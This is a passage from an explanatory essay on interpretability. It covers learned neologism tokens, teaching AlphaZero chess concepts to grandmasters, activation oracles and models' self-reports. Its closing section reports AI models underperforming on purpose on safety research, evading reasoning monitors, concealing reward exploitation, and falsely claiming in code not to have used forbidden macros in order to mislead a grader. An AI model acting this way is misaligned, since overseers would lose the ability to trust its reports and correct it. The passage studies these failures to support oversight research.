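People who tried the system liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control, and the panel helped them expose biased behaviour. This is some evidence that the system is useful, but it is easier to make people feel in control than to give them control, just as people often like explanations that don't help them.

Users who want to change the chatbot's answers can type "I have a doctorate" instead of moving a slider on the panel, and this may work better, given how well prompting does elsewhere. But users can correct the chatbot's estimate of them only if they know about it. Someone whose chatbot has classified them as a teenager without showing them has no reason to mention their age.

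## New words as a channel between people and models

Few methods control a model better than prompting, but a prompt can use only words the model already has. Neologism learning adds new ones. A researcher invents a word, gives it a meaning through example answers, and then uses it in ordinary requests such as "Give me a ~short answer", where the tilde marks the word as new. Hewitt and colleagues introduced the method in their position paper arguing for new words, as a first attempt at a channel for passing concepts between people and models in both directions.

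### How a model learns a word

A language model keeps a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. When a token appears in a prompt, the model looks up its row, a list of numbers called an embedding, and feeds it to the first layer. Neologism learning adds a row:

1. Create a new token and give it a copy of the embedding of an existing word, such as "accurate".
2. Put the token into ordinary prompts, for example by adding "Give me a ~short answer" to a question.
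3. For each prompt, collect a preferred answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding to favour the preferred answers over the rejected ones, and leave every other number in the model as it was.

The model never receives the letters of "~short", which are only a label for the researchers. If the preferred answers were long, the same token would come to mean "long".

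For a given prompt, let *A* be the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and let *B* be the same change for the rejected answer. Training minimises the average of

−log *σ*(*β*(*A* − *B*)) − log *σ*(*βA*),

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and *β* is a constant, 0.2 in the first experiments. The first term comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train models on pairs of answers. It shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens, even if both become less likely. Suppose *A* = −10 and *B* = −30. The preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before, yet the first term has fallen from 0.69 to 0.02. Hewitt and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in early experiments, and the model's text degenerated. The second term discourages this, since in the example it rises from 0.69 to 2.13. (Their printed formula has a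 plus sign where DPO has a minus, probably a misprint.)

Like a new word, a soft prompt consists of trained embeddings, but developers put it in front of every input, and nobody is meant to use it in a sentence. The user decides when to use a new word, and the model's output is unchanged when the prompt doesn't include it. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes how the model responds to every prompt, and steering requires software that changes the hidden states while the model runs. A new word is part of the prompt, so a user can put "not" or "extremely" in front of it. But training one requires access to the weights, so customers of a proprietary model can't add their own.

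### The first tests

The first experiments used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and questions from LIMA, a collection of varied instructions. Two of the new words were meant to convey a human concept to the model.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, wrote answers to 700 questions and revised them until they had the right length. Its first attempts served as the rejected answers. On the test questions, Gemma never met the length limits when asked in plain English, but it met them much more often with the new word. The test measured only length, however. In the published example, Gemma writes a tiramisu recipe of the right length that lists ladyfingers as an ingredient but never uses them.

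The other word stood for diversity, and its training favoured new answers over ones Gemini had already given. The test was a single prompt asking for a whole number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always answers 5 or 7, so 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time, whereas ten uniformly random guesses would find it 69% of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

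In the other direction, Hewitt and colleagues tried to learn what makes Gemma rate an answer as good. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and rated them from 1 to 5. The top-rated answer became the preferred example and the bottom-rated one the rejected example. The researchers then used the word learned from these pairs to request answers that were "extremely" good and "extremely not" good. Gemma rated 50 samples of each, and the averages were 3.8 and 3.2, respectively.

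This is weak evidence that the word improved anything, because Gemma gives most answers a 4 and the word only got a 3.8. The difference may come mostly from the negated request, which could make Gemma refuse to answer, and Gemma rates refusals low. A comparison with the English word "good" would have helped. The researchers did learn that Gemma gives lower ratings to answers that dispute the premise of a question, even when the objection is correct, but they could see this in the ratings without a new word.

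### Seven concepts on a newer model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran a larger test on Gemma-3-4B. A stronger model wrote example answers to 700 questions, three for each, following instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". The rejected answers showed Gemma's usual behaviour. The researchers trained one word for each of seven concepts and tried it on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual answers and the examples:

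(score with the word − usual score) / (example score − usual score).

The last column of the table gives the same score when a description based on Gemma's account of the word replaces it in the prompt.

| Concept (measure) | Usual | Examples | New word | Gap closed by word | Gap closed by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% | 39% |
| Short (words) | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% | 110% |
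| One sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% | 100% |
| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answer (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% | 127% |
| Average | | | | 92% | 83% |

Six of the seven words reproduced the examples almost completely, but the word for long answers mostly failed. The average fell from 92% to 70% when the training objective simply made the example answers more likely.

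Training may matter less for stronger models. The researchers also tried to teach five of the words by putting ten examples in the prompt. This closed 46% of the gap for Gemma, but 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They also trained words for five concepts from AxBench, such as references to islands. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, the words averaged 1.79, compared with 1.82 for the English prompts that had produced the training examples and 0.11 for prompts that didn't mention the concept. The words therefore worked about as well as the descriptions they replaced, which is a good result for a single embedding. These results don't show whether a new word can convey anything that English can't.

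### Asking a model what its new word means

The training examples show a concept without describing it, yet Gemma could sometimes explain what a new word meant. When explaining the word for wrong answers, it described them as involving "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and being like "a digital shrug". Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call this self-verbalization.

Since a model may make up such a description, they check it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in a prompt with the description and measure whether the model still behaves the same way.

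The method began with an informal experiment. The researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers. Gemma's response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "absence" and "lack". When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the examples. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same instruction also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new embedding, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

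They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to the new word but that affects models similarly. The most striking result is that the effect transfers to Gemini, which suggests that the association isn't specific to one model. But the comparison was with questions that had no added request, and other words in the same slot also shorten answers. "Give me an accurate answer" cut Gemma's average from 787 words to 597, and "identical" cut it to 381. "Record" left the number of sentences unchanged, so the choice of word does matter. A person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it.

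Some of the other synonyms probably describe where an embedding started, not what it learned. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for one-sentence answers began as a copy of "accurate", and in one transcript Gemma offered its sentence as an example of an "accurate" answer. For the word for long answers, Gemma correctly suggested "detailed" and "lengthy", but asking for a "detailed" answer made its answers slightly shorter. Across the seven words, the most common synonym closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best one closed 39%.

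The longer descriptions did much better, at 83%, but Gemma didn't write them alone. The researchers asked it twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the answers into an instruction, so Gemini could see how Gemma wrote as well as what it said about the word. When the researchers asked what flattering answers were like, Gemma called them "almost robotic, and often overly formal" in one reply and a playful way of avoiding the question in another, while praising the user's brilliant mind. Gemini's instruction asked for warm compliments and closed 100% of the gap. This result may have come more from the tone of the transcripts than from Gemma's insight into the word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues raise the same possibility for "like".

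A description can also pass the plug-in test while being wrong. The description of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself, because gibberish is not a correct answer. But the examples came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, and the description doesn't mention facts. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description has the intended effect on a particular score, not that the description is faithful.

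### Using new words in sentences

Hewitt and colleagues prefer words to other tools partly because words combine, but the early words combined unevenly. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had trained each one in a single sentence, "Give me a ~short answer". Across several phrasings, the average for five of the words dropped from 101% to 75%, and with two words in one request it was 52%. Training with 16 phrasings, and for about ten times as long, raised the average to 96% across phrasings and 76% for two words together.

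They then trained three words together: ~short, ~numerical for answers with more numbers, and ~likely for answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. ~likely is the closest thing in the study to a machine concept, because people can't tell from reading an answer what probability Gemini assigns it. For all three at once, the combined score was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for a prompt containing five examples. The training data included every combination, so this didn't test whether the words work in new combinations. The percentages below show how often the answers had each property.

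| Request | Short | More numbers | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ~short | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| ~numerical | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| ~likely | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| ~numerical, ~likely | 4% | 77% | 24% |
| ~short, ~numerical | 40% | 89% | 55% |
| All three | 39% | 47% | 67% |

Asking for a short answer produced a likely one slightly more often than asking for a likely answer did, so brevity may be much of what ~likely means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues correctly point out that ~likely can't mean only "short", because only 4% of the answers were short when they asked for ~numerical and ~likely together. Adding ~likely to ~numerical also raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%, but that is far below the 67% that ~likely produced when most of the answers were short.

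New words that are trained separately can work together if their training examples combine them with skills the model already has. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught a small model operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. They then froze its weights and trained two new words, each 20 tokens long, for two further operations. Each word's training examples mixed the new operation with familiar ones. When a new word was combined with a familiar operation that its examples had left out, the model was right 85% of the time for one word and 72% for the other. These figures fell to 36% and 46% if the examples showed the new operation only on its own. The two new words also worked together, although they had not been trained together, and did better than a prompt with up to 200 examples.

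The same thing worked in English, on a smaller scale. Berthon and colleagues trained separate words for "modus ponens" and "statistical syllogism", two forms of argument that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model handled badly. Given both words, the model could usually write a short text containing both forms, though the test had only 50 requests.

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained new words for requirements such as "in Spanish" or "in 10 to 50 words", and another new word for "and". They trained each requirement word to reproduce the model's output probabilities under the corresponding English instruction. They trained the word for "and" on pairs of requirements, and it also worked for new pairs and for groups of three. It was essential for combining words in ways not covered in training, which counts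 somewhat against the hope that new words will simply fit the grammar a model has already learned.

### Whether plain English works as well

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, December 2025) compared new words with the fine-tuning method LoRA on Mistral 7B. The researchers trained ~short for answers under 50 words and ~kidmode for answers suited to schoolchildren, and tested both on 300 questions. Another language model rated from 1 to 10 how suitable the ~kidmode answers were for children.

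| Method | ~short (average words) | ~kidmode (rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 303 | 3.0 |
| English instruction | 55 | 6.9 |
| New word | 53 | 6.1 |
| LoRA | 346 | 5.7 |
| Both new words together | 82 | 4.1 |
| Training examples | 41 | 7.5 |

The new words beat LoRA while training 4,096 numbers instead of 3.4 million. However, LoRA's average length for short answers is so high because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit, and its median was only 76 words. Park and colleagues also used the same settings for both methods and didn't look for ones that suited LoRA, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning can work. The comparison with the English instruction is more important, because the instruction matched the new word on length and beat it on suitability for children without any training.

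Mistral also described ~kidmode answers with made-up words, "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to produce "~kidmode", because the new word never appeared in an answer during training.

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new word on definitions instead of example answers. They took 20 paragraphs explaining hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model, and replaced each use of the term with a new token. They trained the token's embedding to help an 8-billion-parameter Llama model predict the surrounding text, then used the token to tell the model not to hallucinate while it answered 1,000 factual questions.

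| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
| New word, negated | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| All the definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |

The model had evidently learned something about the concept, because telling it to generate what the new word referred to raised hallucinations to 31.2%. But negating the word mainly made the model answer less often, and four words of English had much the same effect.

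New words have done better when a request has several parts. Radevski and colleagues report that their tokens met combinations of requirements more often than English instructions did, and that using both together worked best. Since each token copies the effect of an instruction, the tokens make models follow requests more reliably but don't expand what people can express. The same is true of the length word for Gemma 2B, since English already had words for that request but Gemma couldn't act on them.

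### Using a word without sharing its meaning

A person can type ~likely and get answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability, without knowing what makes them more probable. Using the word this way passes the position paper's test of usefulness, but the person hasn't learned the model's concept.

Even when the concept comes from a person, the model may learn little more than to follow instructions that use the word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested whether models could use new words as names, which required recognising the concept in a text and saying consistently which of two texts showed more of it. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a ~short answer" failed this test in 11 of 12 runs on two small Qwen models. Training on direct questions, such as whether a text contains the concept, nearly always fixed this. A child who fetched a red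 ball on request but couldn't say which of two balls was red wouldn't yet know the word "red", and the same seems true of models and many of the new words.

Their results on self-description were also mixed, although the models were much larger than Gemma-3-4B. They asked three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters for the meaning of a word trained on reckless sports advice. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", but it sometimes gave "risky" or "careless". Gemma's answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", much like its answers for an untrained token. The word was trained differently from the earlier ones, so this isn't a direct replication.

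The new word still worked as a training prompt in all three models, which depended on users being unable to type it. Developers sometimes train a model on harmful examples under a prompt that asks for the harm, so that the model ties the behaviour to the prompt and shows it less elsewhere. But any user can type an ordinary prompt, so Africa and Holmes used a new word and deleted it before release. In Qwen, typing the English description of the sports trait produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after training with an English prompt, and 0.1% after training with the new word. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment, and an automated search for prompts partly brought the sports trait back in Gemma and OLMo. Still, this may be the most practical use of new words so far, although it gives developers control over the model with hardly any communication.

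The main difficulty in using new words to learn from models is that someone must first supply examples that express the concept. Examples of a human concept usually come from a model following an English instruction, so English could already convey it. For a machine concept, researchers need some way to sort the examples, such as Gemma's ratings or Gemini's probabilities. New words could be valuable when researchers have such a score and can't explain it, but researchers can't use them to discover a concept that nobody has found a way to measure. Someone also has to work out what each new word means. None of these studies taught a new word to people and tested whether they could predict what the model would do with it.

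## What people can learn from a model

Researchers have taught a machine's concepts to people at least once, using chess puzzles instead of new words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and human players lacked, then taught these ideas to four of the world's best players. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. This is the strongest evidence so far that people can learn a machine concept, but the study was very small and had no control group.

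### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts correspond closely to AlphaZero's hidden states. But researchers can't list the concepts that people lack and check for each one, so Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out promising continuations. The search ends with one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that the concept is a direction *v* in the hidden states. If *z*⁺ₜ is the hidden state after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ is the hidden state at the same point in a rejected line, they look for the *v* that

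minimises |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v·z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v·z*⁻ₜ for every *t*.

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. They point the other way if the plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. Minimising the sum sets most of the entries of *v* to zero, which keeps the concept simple. (A vector of all zeros would satisfy the printed constraints, so the researchers presumably also required some margin.)

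The researchers applied this method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas the program learned late. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also tested the method on known human concepts. For themes from a set of strategy puzzles, the constraints held for 90% to 92% of new examples. Pushing the hidden states along a theme's direction could also improve AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on that theme.

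The method produces many concepts, and most are useless or already familiar. The researchers first checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This check eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

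They then tested whether each concept was novel by reconstructing its direction twice, once with basis vectors from the hidden states for human games and once with basis vectors from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's vectors gave the smaller error regardless of how many were used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of concepts passed both tests. The novelty test is the less convincing of the two because the concepts came from positions in AlphaZero's games, which alone might make vectors from those games fit better.

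### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four after it. In the lesson, they saw the first set of puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no name or description of the concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers published the scores without the players' names.

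| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but these counts make it 9.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The detour helps because the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. Without that pawn, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the move "clever". On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

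Another concept involved preferring space to material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle afterwards. Overall, the players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did as well as before on three and got worse on two.

### What the chess study can show

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.3. With an error of 0.32, the gain is still statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. Counting only whether players did better or worse on each concept gives eight gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

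Even if the gain is real, the players may have improved by realising that the answers tended to be strange and looking for strange moves, rather than by learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas. They probably do in their own games, but after seeing a dozen solutions in a row, they would still know what kind of answer to expect here.

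A control group would have helped, and the researchers used one when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. They could have added a control without recruiting more grandmasters by teaching each player two of four concepts and then testing all four. If players had improved only on the concepts they were taught, a general taste for odd moves couldn't explain their improvement.

It's also unclear how much the analysis of hidden states contributed. In the lesson, players saw only moves, which any chess program can show. The analysis determined which puzzles they saw. To find out whether it helped, the researchers would have to compare these puzzles with ones chosen more simply, such as random positions from AlphaZero's games.

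The scoring may have hidden some learning. In the second set of puzzles, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, which counted as wrong. The lesson was also short, and the players couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it hadn't played them.

It is also uncertain whether the concepts were new to people. The grandmasters described some ideas as "something new" and "not natural". But provoking a pawn weakness is a standard technique, and Schut and colleagues say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines such techniques. They admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The players may therefore have learned to apply a concept that nobody can yet state.

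The study is best read as a proof of concept, which is how its authors describe it. Its results make it plausible that people can learn from a model's hidden knowledge in a field where examples are easy to produce and a stronger player can check every answer.

### Teaching by conversation

Grandmasters are unusually good at learning from a few positions, and most people would need more help. Ayonrinde proposes two ways to teach people a model's concepts. Pre-Explanation Learning teaches the concepts before giving the explanation that needs them, and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation teaches them through questions and answers. The chess lessons resemble the first. Teaching in advance makes sense for an engineer who will work with the same model for months, but a rejected loan applicant who wants one answer is unlikely to take a course first.

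Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the model itself to do the teaching. They contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers open up a passive model. Agentic interpretability has three components:

- **Proactive assistance.** The model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore without waiting for the right question.
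- **Multi-turn interaction.** The person builds up an understanding over a long conversation, with chances to correct misunderstandings.
- **A mutual mental model.** The model keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and the person forms a better picture of the model.

Chatbots already adapt a little to what a user knows, for instance by taking into account that the user has never heard of gravitational waves. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a new word for one of its own concepts, and set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. They also imagine researchers questioning a model while altering its hidden states, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery.

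These examples are hypothetical, and the method is hard to evaluate. Researchers can show every participant the same heatmap and measure how well the participants do. In a conversation, the person's replies determine what the model explains next, so the person is part of the method. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two people who start with the same question may receive quite different explanations, which makes results hard to reproduce and compare.

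One proposal is to use language models in place of people during early development, but the models were a poor substitute in the tests of GPT-4's explanations.

The final test depends on the person's goal. If the person wants to improve a model, researchers can measure whether the model then behaves more as the person wants. If the person wants to learn a machine concept, researchers can use a simulation test, such as asking the person to guess which new answers the model will rate as good.

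The entanglement may be less of an obstacle than Kim and colleagues suggest. Schools can compare ways of tutoring, even though no two lessons are alike, by assigning pupils at random and giving them all the same exam. Researchers could likewise randomly assign people to a model that tries to teach, an ordinary chatbot they can question freely, or a fixed explanation, and then give them all the same test. This would measure the average benefit but wouldn't show which parts of the conversation produced it.

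A more fundamental drawback is that a conversation covers only what the person and the model happen to bring up, so it may miss an important behaviour. Kim and colleagues accept this trade-off and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work, especially when the model may be deceptive. They also concede that models often don't know why they behave as they do. A model may be like a native speaker who can produce fluent sentences but can't explain the grammar.

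### Answering questions about hidden states

If a model can't explain itself, another model may be able to read its hidden states and answer questions about them in plain language. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach, called LatentQA, in 2024. They gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its hidden states. They then trained a second model to answer questions about those states, such as what tone the assistant takes. Because the instruction determines the right answer, researchers can generate large amounts of training data automatically. The second model may not generalise beyond its training data, a weakness listed in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

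Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider mix of tasks. ("Activation" is another word for the numbers in a hidden state.) An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small trained addition. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the researchers add a recorded hidden state *v* at each placeholder, rescaled to match the oracle's own hidden state *h* there:

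*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

The oracle then writes an answer. Its training included Pan and colleagues' questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which it guessed the words just before or after the ones whose hidden states it received.

The researchers tested oracles on models that other people had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word but never said it, and others followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle did better than the best earlier method for reading a model's internals on both tasks, but it still usually failed to name the secret word. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the earlier method. For the encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%.

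Methods that don't look inside the model were still competitive. One of them starts a user's message with words like "The secret is" and lets the model finish it. The oracles matched or beat the best such method on two of three secret-keeping tests and did worse on the third. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting hallucinations.

An oracle can also give a right answer without revealing anything about the model. Hidden states contain much of the input text, so an oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that. If it reports that a loan applicant is religious, it may just have recovered the sentence about the applicant's church. *Building Better Activation Oracles* gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

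*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes making oracles more useful by training them on better conversations and using hidden states from several layers, but a stricter test is also needed.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced such a test. Researchers train a model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, then give it a prompt containing only a person's name. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the reader has to get it from the model. LatentQA readers did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin. In a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were right about 14% of the time on open models, up from about 5% without training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5.

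The open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. Reading hidden states is therefore a poor substitute for asking a model that has no reason to hide the answer. However, the comparison puts the oracles at a slight disadvantage. The same models did barely better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so their hidden states may not have held the facts in a stable form.

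Oracles also give no reliable sign of when they are guessing. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train theirs to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answered wrongly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a partial remedy of asking an oracle several times and keeping only the answers that most attempts agree on. This filters out random guesses but not consistent mistakes.

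### Descriptions without a question

A question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can guess "yes" because the question would be odd otherwise. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids this problem because it describes a hidden state without being given a question.

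Researchers checked the descriptions against the text the model was reading. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. The check also covers only claims about the text, so it can't show whether a model "suspects a test".

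As an indirect check for test awareness, researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of many Claude Opus 4.6 responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 corresponding descriptions mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as test-aware, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, only two of 50 responses counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Steering the model toward awareness of being tested raised the count, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it about the same.

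This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to test awareness, but the percentages don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. The method also misses cases. In one evaluation that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did.

The most direct test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Investigators who had the descriptions could identify this root cause of the model's quirks without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The descriptions didn't help investigators find more of the individual quirks, though. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some quirks but not the root cause.

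The investigators in this test were language models, so it doesn't show how much a person would learn. In the case of the Russian replies, though, the descriptions did lead human researchers to faulty training data. In both cases, the descriptions conveyed facts about a model in familiar words. No one has yet learned a concept new to humans from an oracle or an autoencoder, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that models may be unable to put some of what they represent into words.

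### Asking a model about itself

The easiest way to learn about a model is to ask it, and there is some evidence that models have access to their internal states. When Lindsey (2025) added a concept's direction to a model's hidden states, the model could sometimes report that something had changed and name the concept. Researchers have also found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Gemma's descriptions of its new words are further evidence of this access, since they often worked when researchers put them back into a prompt.

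But a model with access to a state may still report it inaccurately. Martorell and Bianchi asked their eight models to rate happiness and the other three probed states from 0 to 9 at each turn of a conversation, and compared the ratings with the probes. Where the two were clearly linked, the probe reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading after it.

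Asking a model to rate its state seems to change what the researchers want to measure. The question moved the probe readings by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response moved them just as far. The models did use the internal directions that the probes read to some extent, since steering along them usually changed the ratings as expected. But a rating was more closely related to the probe for the same state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Models with 27 billion parameters did no better than models with 1 billion.

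These results concern numerical ratings of mood-like states, and a model might be more accurate about why it rejected a loan. But in the loan experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited religion even when religion had changed its decision. Both failures could occur without the model intending to deceive anyone.

### When a model doesn't cooperate

Teaching by conversation also assumes that the model is trying to help. In their 2025 proposal, Kim and colleagues wrote that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. Evidence from 2026 makes it less safe to assume that models are trying to help.

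In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A researcher who had asked the model to explain its results could easily have been misled. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI was also cautious about relying on what models write. It found that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly when researchers had instructed them to try. It found no sign that the models were hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

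Kim and colleagues reply that researchers can check a model's statements against its hidden states, as an interrogator checks a suspect's story against physical evidence. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with whatever the researchers found inside it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but the descriptions of its hidden states presented the line as a way to mislead a grader.

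A second case shows why such a reading needs support from another method. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. A separate analysis of the model's internal features indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to lie, as the references to deception might have suggested on their own.

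Checks like these are limited because the reader is itself a language model and can draw its own conclusions, so a description of deception may come from the reader rather than the model under study. The reader can also miss what is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a hidden state contains a concept and whether an oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If such an oracle found no problem, that would be very weak evidence that there was none.

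Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their reader may be honest even when the model isn't, because the reader is rewarded in training for capturing as much of the hidden state as possible. This is plausible but unproven for a model that is trying to hide something. They tested the reader only on a model that researchers had trained to have a secret and on behaviour that was easy to recognise afterwards.

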